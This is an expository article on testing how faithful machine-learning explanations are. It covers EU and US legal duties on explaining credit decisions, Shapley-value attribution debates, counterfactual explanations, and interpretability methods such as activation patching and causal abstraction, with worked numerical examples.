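European standards could have more legal force. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI Act, including one on transparency. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. But the work has run late, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. A draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in preparation then. The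 missing standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone some of the act's duties.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The postponed duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.

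Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human was involved.

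Both articles require that information be provided, but neither specifies a metric. Seth and Sankarapu take Article 13 as a sign that standardised metrics are badly needed. Metrics might help a developer document a system, but Article 13 is about whether the organisation using the system can interpret its output, and no faithfulness score can establish that.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, including Article 13, which is in Section 2. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk on product-safety grounds.

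Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it seems to have kept its original date. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them, is in a postponed section. It is therefore unclear whether refused applicants can already use Article 86. If they can, a bank could have to explain its refusals more than a year before the supplier of its credit model has to provide the information needed to do so.

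### What the EU's top court requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

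The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can run the model can check such a statement by changing the data. The court also required a description of what was "actually applied", which amounts to requiring faithfulness, although it did not prescribe a test. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

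The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those changes were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law.

### The US duty to give principal reasons

US law is more specific about what a lender must disclose. Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to give the principal reasons for a refusal to Congress's 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that this applied equally to lenders using complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains.

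The law requires faithful reasons but does not prescribe a single method of finding them. Under the official interpretation, a lender can, for example, look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

For a traditional scorecard, which adds separate points for each factor, both examples give the same numbers as Shapley values measured against the chosen group. A more complex model raises a new problem because some factors may affect the result only in combination.

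### A bank's procedure and the metric inside it

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for such models, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a lender can name in a notice, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest values, up to a fixed number.

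Nair and colleagues did not present this as a faithfulness metric, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it implies one. Take any group of factors, replace the applicant's values with those of the reference profile, and record how far the predicted risk falls. Also record what share of the reasons named in the notice belongs to that group. Do this for every group except the empty one and the complete one, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. The weight of a group D is proportional to

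1 / [ C(m, |D|) · |D| · (m − |D|) ]

where m is the number of factors, |D| is the number in the group, and C(m, |D|) is the number of possible groups of that size. Among notices of the same length, this correlation gives exactly the same ranking as the average Shapley value of the named factors. The bank's procedure therefore always selects the notice that scores best on this version of faithfulness correlation.

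Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. (The points are log-odds, a rescaled form of the probability of default.) The Shapley values are 2 for short history, 2 for credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. This is how three possible two-reason notices compare:

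| Reasons named | Average Shapley value | Implied faithfulness score | Fall in risk if both factors match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, short history | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Short history, credit use | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The procedure selects late payments and inquiries. Selecting by comprehensiveness, the fall in the last column, would instead lead to late payments and short history, because removing just one of the two interacting factors removes the whole 4-point penalty.

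Correcting only the credit use figure would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either factor listed in the notice. If that figure were wrong in the applicant's file, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

### Which of these choices does the law support?

Shanklin and colleagues look for support in the wording of the rules and the purposes of the notice. Congress wanted the duty to explain decisions to discourage lenders from discriminating, which works only if they give their real reasons. The notice should also show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their application or correct errors.

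These considerations support the argument for a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A comparison with someone far above the threshold may give weight to shortcomings that would not have prevented approval. Nair and colleagues' procedure permits a profile close to the threshold, but their illustration doesn't use one.

The notice's educational purpose supports using a profile near the threshold more strongly than the text does. One official example uses such a profile, but the other uses the average of all applicants, who may be well above or below the threshold. A bank could probably defend either comparison.

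The text and purposes of the rules leave open how to treat the interacting factors. Splitting the 4 points equally avoids counting them twice, which makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the score. But if the notice should identify the correction that would help the applicant most, the split can hide it. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor affected the applicant, so the rules neither require these shares nor specify how to use them to rank the reasons.

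Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not always work either. Suppose both factors were bad, and the 4-point penalty applied if either was. Correcting one would leave the penalty in place, so each would appear to have no effect, although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its choice. They don't examine whether the law supports the other parts of the implied metric, such as the use of a correlation.

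### Toolkits and their limits

Researchers have made more progress on shared software. Dembinsky and colleagues counted 27 metrics for feature attributions in Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, and 11 for faithfulness and stability in OpenXAI. Quantus's categories include faithfulness, robustness and complexity. One OpenXAI metric adds noise to every feature except the highest-ranked ones. If the ranking is right, the output should change little.

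A toolkit partly standardises the test procedure. If two teams use the same function with the same settings, they calculate the same quantity, which is not guaranteed when each writes its own version of "sufficiency". But they still have to choose the toolkit, the metric and the settings, including what replaces a removed feature. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found 86 metrics across 17 toolkits.

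Seth and Sankarapu criticise Quantus for having trouble matching explanations to human judgement, and OpenXAI for relying on synthetic data. The Quantus criticism is about plausibility, not faithfulness.

The software is available, but not everyone knows how to use it. For *Position*, a paper arguing for better foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and only 12 had used quantitative metrics. Eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who find explanations useful.

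### A map of 41 kinds of metric

VXAI, a review by Dembinsky and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, is the broadest attempt to organise the metrics. It sorts 41 groups of metrics by the quality they test, the type of explanation, and how far the tester has to intervene.

The review distinguishes seven qualities. Explanations should be short (parsimony) and match human expectations (plausibility). They should be available for every case (coverage), reflect the model's reasoning (fidelity) and stay similar for similar cases (continuity). Repeated runs should give the same result (consistency), and the method should be fast and widely applicable (efficiency). Eighteen groups test fidelity directly and three more test it in part, the most for any quality, while only one tests efficiency.

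The levels of intervention range from looking at the explanation alone to building data or models with known answers:

| What the tester does | Groups of metrics |
|---|---|
| Examines the explanation and the input | 13 |
| Also observes the model's outputs or internal processes | 13 |
| Changes the input | 7 |
| Changes the model | 6 |
| Uses specially prepared data or models | 2 |

A category's size is a poor guide to how much researchers use it. The last row has only two groups, but one of them, tests on datasets with known or human-marked answers, has 119 references, more than any other group. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but only two have documented uses for explanations in ordinary language, which are becoming more important as language models spread.

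VXAI provides a vocabulary and a list of properties. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the metrics against one another, and they report that few have a clear threshold for a good explanation. They rank fidelity first because a short, stable and plausible explanation is little use if it misrepresents the model. But this doesn't help a tester choose among the 18 groups of metrics that test fidelity directly.

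### Cards and checklists

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, by Gipiškis and Kurasova, proposes that every paper introducing a metric include a standard form with 12 fields in four sections. Researchers use it to state which property the metric tests, its assumptions and the settings in which they tried it. They also describe the metric's known failures, how someone could game it, and which result should take priority if it conflicts with another metric.

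The example card for the deletion curve includes information that a score alone would not give. It lists the assumption that the replacement for missing pixels does not break the model artificially. It also lists a way to cheat, which is to pick pixels whose removal merely makes the picture look unnatural. If deletion conflicts with insertion, the recommendation is to use deletion when the user needs to find features that the model can't do without.

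The example describes a high deletion score as good, but in the test by Petsiuk and colleagues a good heat map has a small area under the curve. The form has no field for a metric's formula or for whether higher or lower scores are better, although papers already differ on both. It also covers only new metrics, but many of the choices that change a result, such as the baseline, are made each time someone applies an existing one. Gipiškis and Kurasova deliberately don't require any particular metric or validation procedure, and they acknowledge that the form can't settle whether two papers mean the same thing by "faithfulness".

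Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on explanation methods. A paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal. It should also name a real use and test the explanation there with the intended users. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 conference papers. It classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what they wanted an explanation to achieve. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25, so these figures are approximate. If they are roughly right, many papers claim to test faithfulness without formally defining the goal the test should serve.

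Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have similar concerns. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed results and criticisms after a paper appears, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They also want auditors to be able to trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their preliminary guidelines include testing on random examples instead of hand-picked ones, running the method on a random model, and confirming correlations by intervening. They warn that passing a checklist can give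 a false sense of rigour, and call their guidelines "guides, not doctrines". MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, has public leaderboards, but a leaderboard can't by itself show whether a study's claims follow from its experiments.

### Standardise the report or the score?

A standard report is easier to agree on than a standard metric, because nobody has to give up the metric they prefer. In the credit example, if every bank had reported its reference profile and how it divided joint effects, an auditor could have seen why two banks with the same model gave different reasons.

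But a report leaves the judgement to the reader, and a regulator with thousands of refusal notices needs some way to decide which ones are unacceptable. A company can also describe a poor test in full, or report only the metric it does best on.

A standard score would make comparisons quicker and might leave less room for this, but it would impose one meaning of faithfulness on uses that need different ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark because tasks, users and criteria of success differ. Developers might also design explanations to do well on the official metric. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that some methods already optimise a metric while generating the explanation, so a good score on that metric afterwards is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

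For now it makes more sense to standardise reports across the field, and to standardise scores only for particular uses. US credit notices are a good candidate for a standard score, because the law already requires accurate reasons and the notice has a known purpose. A regulator would have to specify the reference profile, how to treat joint effects and how much error to tolerate. Experiments could show how often each rule would change the reasons that applicants receive. But the regulator would still have to decide whether a principal reason is the factor with the largest share of the score or the one that would help the applicant most if corrected.

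## What makes an explanation causal?

Whether correcting a factor would help an applicant is a causal question. People often confuse whether a feature causes the outcome in the world, such as a default or a disease, with whether it causes the model's output.

*cc-Shapley* gives an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

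where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population 15% of patients have diabetes, and one breakfast has no effect on who has it.

Breakfast is therefore a suppressor variable, which a good model uses to correct the glucose reading. After a light breakfast (C = 30), a typical reading is 97 for a healthy patient and 137 for a diabetic one, so a patient with a reading of 140 has diabetes with a probability above 99%. After a heavy breakfast (C = 110), the typical readings are 129 and 169, and the probability for a reading of 140 is below 1%. Changing C in the model's input reverses the diagnosis, although C doesn't affect the disease. Someone who read C's negative attribution as a fact about health would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

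Even if a model has learned only correlations, its output still has causes, because a computer calculates it from the inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) therefore treats the inputs as causes of the output, regardless of what causes what outside the computer.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, and the blood test can illustrate all of them. The first kind, association, is about what we learn from observing a value. For example, a patient with a high reading is more likely than average to have diabetes.

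Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a value. Pearl writes do(G = 180) for replacing the equation for the glucose reading G with the fixed value 180. If a nurse picked patients at random and gave each enough glucose to bring the reading to 180, 15% of them would still have diabetes, because the reading doesn't cause the disease. But typing 180 into the model in place of a lower reading would raise the model's output.

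A counterfactual describes how one particular case would have turned out under different conditions. For example, a healthy patient has a reading of 140 after the heavy breakfast. To find what it would have been without breakfast, we first calculate this patient's noise, which is 140 − 85 − 44 = 11. We then set C to 0 and keep the noise the same, which gives 85 + 0 + 11 = 96.

Outside an invented example, nobody knows the equations or the noise exactly. It is much easier to find out what a model would have done with a different input, because a tester can change the input and run the model again. A tester can do the same with a network's activations.

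### One feature stored twice

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income as the difference from the average and stores it in two identical columns, x1 and x2, so both have a mean of zero. Its model reads only the first, so f(x) = x1. Janzing and colleagues use nearly the same example, with values of 0 and 1.

The two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared treat an unknown column differently. If the other column is known, the observational (or conditional) version fills in the same value, while the interventional version averages over the whole population. For an applicant with 10 in both columns, the average outputs are:

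| Known features | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 10 | 10 |
| x2 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the observational version, x2 adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 5, and so does x1. In general, each gets x1/2. In the interventional version, x2 never adds anything, so it gets 0 and x1 gets the full 10.

Janzing and colleagues think only the second answer is right, since the model ignores x2. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational averages, but their software approximated these by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional averages. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was correct and warn against "improving" it.

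They also compared both versions on linear models, defining the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional values came closer to this. But for a linear model, interventional Shapley values equal this product exactly, so the experiment can't show which version is right.

A model that read only x2 would give every real applicant the same score as the bank's model does, and its observational Shapley values would also be the same. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) describes this as a limitation of all purely observational criteria, because different mechanisms can look identical. Changing one column and rerunning the models would distinguish them, but only by using an applicant whose columns disagree, which none of the bank's real applicants' columns do.

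### The case for realistic inputs

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object to interventional Shapley values because calculating them mixes features from different people or objects, which produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Perturbation metrics have the same problem.

The test used artificial data with 20 features. In a normal case, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to one of these values and the rest are close to the other. The model detected every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five largest attributions. Interventional values failed in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational values failed far less often. The interventional calculation produces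 outliers itself because it mixes cases near 0 with cases near 1.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional value for sex was zero. The observational values were similar for both networks.

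The zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex would not change the output. But the new network can presumably get much of the same information from other features, so the zero would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether men and women still got different predictions.

Observational values can help with that question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the credit these values give to unused but correlated features could reveal hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but add that an ordinary correlation check could too.

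*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both versions, since observational values require a model of how the features are related and interventional values require running the model on unfamiliar inputs. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq and two of Janzing's co-authors, Blöbaum and Minorics, propose a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but runs the model only on realistic inputs. They also criticise observational values for depending too much on the data.

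The interventional version is the better starting point because faithfulness concerns what the model does, but the tester still has to check how much the result depends on strange inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper state which version it calculates.

### Should the explanation include causes outside the model?

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) disputes the distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw between a feature in the world and the number entered in the model. It argues that an explanation should include how features affect one another before they reach the model. Causal Shapley values therefore use the average output the model would give if someone changed a feature in the world, including any effects this had on other features.

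In the example of the two columns, this makes the answer depend on why x1 and x2 are equal:

| Relation in the world | Causal Shapley value of x1 | Causal Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 determines x2 | 10 | 0 |
| x2 determines x1 | 5 | 5 |
| Something else determines both | 10 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 5 | 5 |

If x2 determines x1, changing x2 changes the output through x1. An asymmetric variant, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, would then give x2 all 10 points, although the model does not use x2 directly.

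Heskes and colleagues applied their method to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional values gave almost the same explanation for both predictions, mainly the temperature. Causal values also credited the season, which affects the temperature, so they distinguished a cool day for October from a mild one for December.

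People may well find the second explanation more natural, but Heskes and colleagues leave testing this to future user studies. That explanation also describes the model and the climate together, so an error could come from either part. To produce it, someone has to supply at least a rough order of causes. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead tries to discover the causal relations from data, but *cc-Shapley* points out that observations alone generally can't determine them. If the assumed relations are wrong, the attributions can be wrong even when the analyst has complete access to the model.

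### Counterfactual explanations and real choices

The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed need no causal knowledge of the world. A computer searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (s(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score far from the target, and the second penalises large changes to the original input x. The search raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target.

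For the refused applicant in the first section, who earned £30,000 and owed £12,000, either £5,000 more income or £7,000 less debt would be enough. So would £3,000 more income and £4,000 less debt (33 − 8 − 4 − 6 = 15). Many other combinations would also work, because many different applicants score 15 or more.

Which one is closest depends on the measure of distance. In pounds, the income change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies. If income typically varies by £10,000 and debt by £20,000, the income change counts as 0.5 and the debt change as 0.35, which makes the debt change smaller. Neither calculation measures which change would be easier for this applicant.

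Acting on an explanation can also change more than one input. Suppose the applicant borrows £6,000 for a training course and then gets a job that pays £5,000 more. The explanation implied a score of 19, but the applicant now owes £18,000, scores 35 − 18 − 4 = 13, and is refused again. The explanation was correct about the model, which would have accepted someone with £5,000 more income and the same debt. Heskes and colleagues criticise counterfactual methods for ignoring such side effects. Other researchers have used causal graphs to find counterfactuals that account for them.

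### The effect of one concept in a text

A text has no column for gender or work experience, so a tester can't change a concept by replacing one number. To measure a concept's effect on a model, the tester needs a second version of the text:

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

Here f gives the model's probability for each class, and x′ is the text as it would read if the concept had a different value. If changing the food from good to bad in a restaurant review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect on that probability is −0.5. An explanation method has to estimate the effect without seeing x′, and a benchmark compares the estimate with the measured effect.

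CEBaB (Abraham and colleagues, 2022) was the first dataset for testing explanation methods this way. People edited short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, such as the food or the service. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERTy* that many popular methods estimated the effects of these changes poorly, often no better than a simple method that compared reviews with matching concepts. They also point out that an edited review is only an approximation, because nobody knows what the reviewer would have written after a different meal.

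Toker and colleagues therefore wrote the causal model themselves. Their three datasets contain interviews about violence against nurses, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. For each text, equations set the values of at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes the text using those values, an invented persona and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate any concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the persona, template and noise the same and turn off randomness in the writing. This gives 3,247 pairs of texts, which average about 310 to 350 words per text.

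They tested explanations of five models. The table gives average results for four of the methods. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a class's probability.

| Method | Error (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match with a text that has similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
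| Match with a similar text, using general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The best method was much more accurate for DeBERTa (error 0.16), a small network that the researchers had trained on the task, than for GPT-4o (error 0.48). One possible reason is that the network used for matching was trained similarly to DeBERTa, and so relied on the same features.

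Rewriting had done better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB treats as the right answer. The benchmarks may also measure different effects. An editor who changes an applicant's gender might leave the rest of the statement alone, whereas LIBERTy also changes the education and work experience that depend on gender in its equations. Janzing and colleagues disagree with Heskes and colleagues over much the same choice. But the rewriting instructions allowed dependent concepts to change, so this difference probably explains only part of the reversal.

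The same choice affects what the benchmark can show about discrimination. Toker and colleagues report that models not trained on the task, including GPT-4o, reacted less to race, gender and age, and suggest that developers had trained them to do so. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the other four models did. In the job applications, gender affects the correct assessment only through factors such as education and experience. A model could therefore ignore every mention of gender and still show a gender effect by responding to the applicant's qualifications.

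## How does one test causally what a model computes inside?

To find out how a network arrives at its outputs, researchers have to look at its activations. They often start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from those activations. If a probe trained on a bank's network can predict whether an applicant has missed a payment, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

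Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. They used networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some of them only on past-tense sentences, so that knowing the tense could not help. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from the activations of one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data in mixed tenses.

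Much of this information probably came from the networks' initial word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Another program had already learned these vectors from text. When networks trained on the full data started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of a probe finding information that a network doesn't use. The network adds three digits, a, b and c. Its three units compute a + b, a + b + c, and c, but the output depends only on the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first unit, yet setting that unit to 9 leaves the output at 6.

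### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching changes an activation during a run to see whether the output depends on it. For example, GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If Mary is the one giving the drink, it should answer "John". A tester can use the two sentences like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence in which John gives the drink, and record how far the score for "Mary" is above the score for "John".
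2. Run it on the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and save one activation.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the same activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers compute from the replacement, and compare the new scores with those from step 1.

These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in the first run and by 1 after the swap. Then the activation carried something that the answer depended on. If the lead stays at 4, the network may not use the activation, both sentences may have produced the same value, or another component may have compensated for the change.

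Researchers can also do the reverse and put an activation from the first sentence into a run on the second, which shows whether that activation alone is enough to restore the answer "Mary".

Replacing a component's output changes what every later component receives from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that a tester can be more precise by patching a single connection, so that only one later component receives the new value.

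### Zero, an average or another input?

Some researchers set the activation to zero instead of copying a value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual level. Another method adds random noise to the word vectors and copies the resulting activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that both methods can push a network far from its normal activations.

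Replacing an activation with its average over many inputs preserves its usual level. This removes whatever varies between those inputs, such as which name a component outputs, and keeps whatever they share, such as the fact that it outputs a name. The result depends on which inputs go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Lucy gave a drink to". In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved information about the repetition that the model needs.

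Replacing an activation with its average can give the model a value that no real input produces. Suppose an activation is 2 for half of all inputs and −2 for the other half, and the next layer outputs its absolute value. Every real input gives an output of 2, but the average activation is 0, which gives an output of 0. If the tester instead copies the activation from other inputs, the output is always 2, which correctly shows that the sign doesn't matter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that the first method averages the activations, while the second averages the effects of many swaps.

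Copying a value from another input can only reveal what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden. Copying values between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that represent that the answer is a political leader. Also, although the network produces the copied value on the other input, the combination of that value with the rest of the run may not occur in normal runs.

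### Does the activation store a + b or b + c?

Patching can show that an activation affects the output without showing what it represents. An interchange intervention tests a specific hypothesis about what it represents by making the same swap in the network and in a proposed algorithm, then comparing their outputs.

Suppose another network adds three digits, and we know that one of its activations matters. The activation might store a + b, with c added later, or b + c, with a added later. We run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the activation with its value from a source input, (4, 5, 6). If the activation stores a + b, the new output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If it stores b + c, the new output should be 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The network outputs 12, which fits both hypotheses, so this pair of inputs can't tell us which is right.

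Changing the last digit of the source from 6 to 7 distinguishes them:

| What the activation stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The first source failed to distinguish the two hypotheses because both a and c were 3 higher than in the base. Whenever a and c change by the same amount, the hypotheses predict the same output. A tester who always made the source by adding the same number to all three digits could run thousands of swaps and find perfect support for both. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory behind these tests does not specify which interventions to try, so the tester has to choose inputs on which the hypotheses disagree.

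Language models raise the same problem. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions. An activation might store the position of the correct choice or the letter printed next to it. Suppose the correct choice is fourth in the base question and second in the source question, and both questions label their choices A to D. After the source question's activation is swapped into the base question, both hypotheses predict "B", so the test can't distinguish them. If the source question labels its choices K, Q, R and T instead, the position hypothesis still predicts "B", but the letter hypothesis predicts "Q".

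A successful swap may make the model give a wrong answer that the experimenter predicted. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, the base is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a 1, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. If an activation stores whether to carry, copying it from the source into the base should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. A swap that merely made the model worse at arithmetic would be unlikely to produce exactly this error.

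### From matching outputs to causal abstraction

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs match for 900 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 90%.

IIA depends heavily on which inputs are tested. Suppose the adding network stores a + b. For pairs of random inputs, the b + c hypothesis would have an IIA of 6.7%, because a and c rarely change by the same amount. On a test set where they always do, its IIA would be 100%.

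IIA can also be high because many swaps should leave the output unchanged, and swapping an activation that the network ignores always does. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to swaps that should change the algorithm's output.

Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a language network they had trained further to judge the logical relation between two sentences containing words like "every" and "no". BERT was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for an LSTM. The proposed algorithm first works out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines the results. They took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs at each location.

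Probes found the relation between the two object phrases, such as "no bread" and "some bread", at nearly every location. Swaps showed that the network used it at only a few. The best location was in the fourth layer, but even there the network matched the algorithm on only part of the data, so the explanation covers only that part. The LSTM matched the algorithm on far fewer examples.

Causal abstraction is the exact relation that IIA approximates. It requires an alignment map that translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

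τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" computes all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting values must give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

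Suppose the adding network stores a + b multiplied by 10. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the activation is 30, and we replace it with 90, the activation for the source input (4, 5, 7). If we intervene first, the network continues from 90 and outputs 12, and its state then translates to a + b = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12. If we translate first, "set the activation to 90" becomes "set a + b to 9", and the algorithm computes 9 + 3 = 12, so both orders give the same values for a + b, c and the output.

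A translation from a network's states to an algorithm's variables may discard detail. In one example, a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two units. The first unit is 1 if only the first input is 1, the second unit is 1 if only the second input is 1, and both units are 0 if the inputs are equal. The algorithm has a single variable for whether the inputs are equal, so the network states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both translate to "not equal".

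The condition has to hold for every intervention that the alignment map covers, but IIA only measures how often it held for the swaps tested. With three digits there are a million ordered pairs of inputs, so a tester could try them all. That is impossible for most language tasks, so even a perfect IIA is evidence from a sample. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the condition the fundamental rule of abstraction, but add that researchers have not agreed which of several related versions suits which situation.

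### When a variable is spread over several units

Often no single unit stores the variable. Suppose the adding network has two units that each hold a mixture:

first unit = 0.6·(a + b) − 0.8·c

second unit = 0.8·(a + b) + 0.6·c

The sum a + b is still there, as 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second. It is a direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the units. Swapping either unit on its own changes both a + b and c, so neither swap gives the 12 that the a + b hypothesis predicts:

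| Run | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | −0.2 | 11.4 | 16 |
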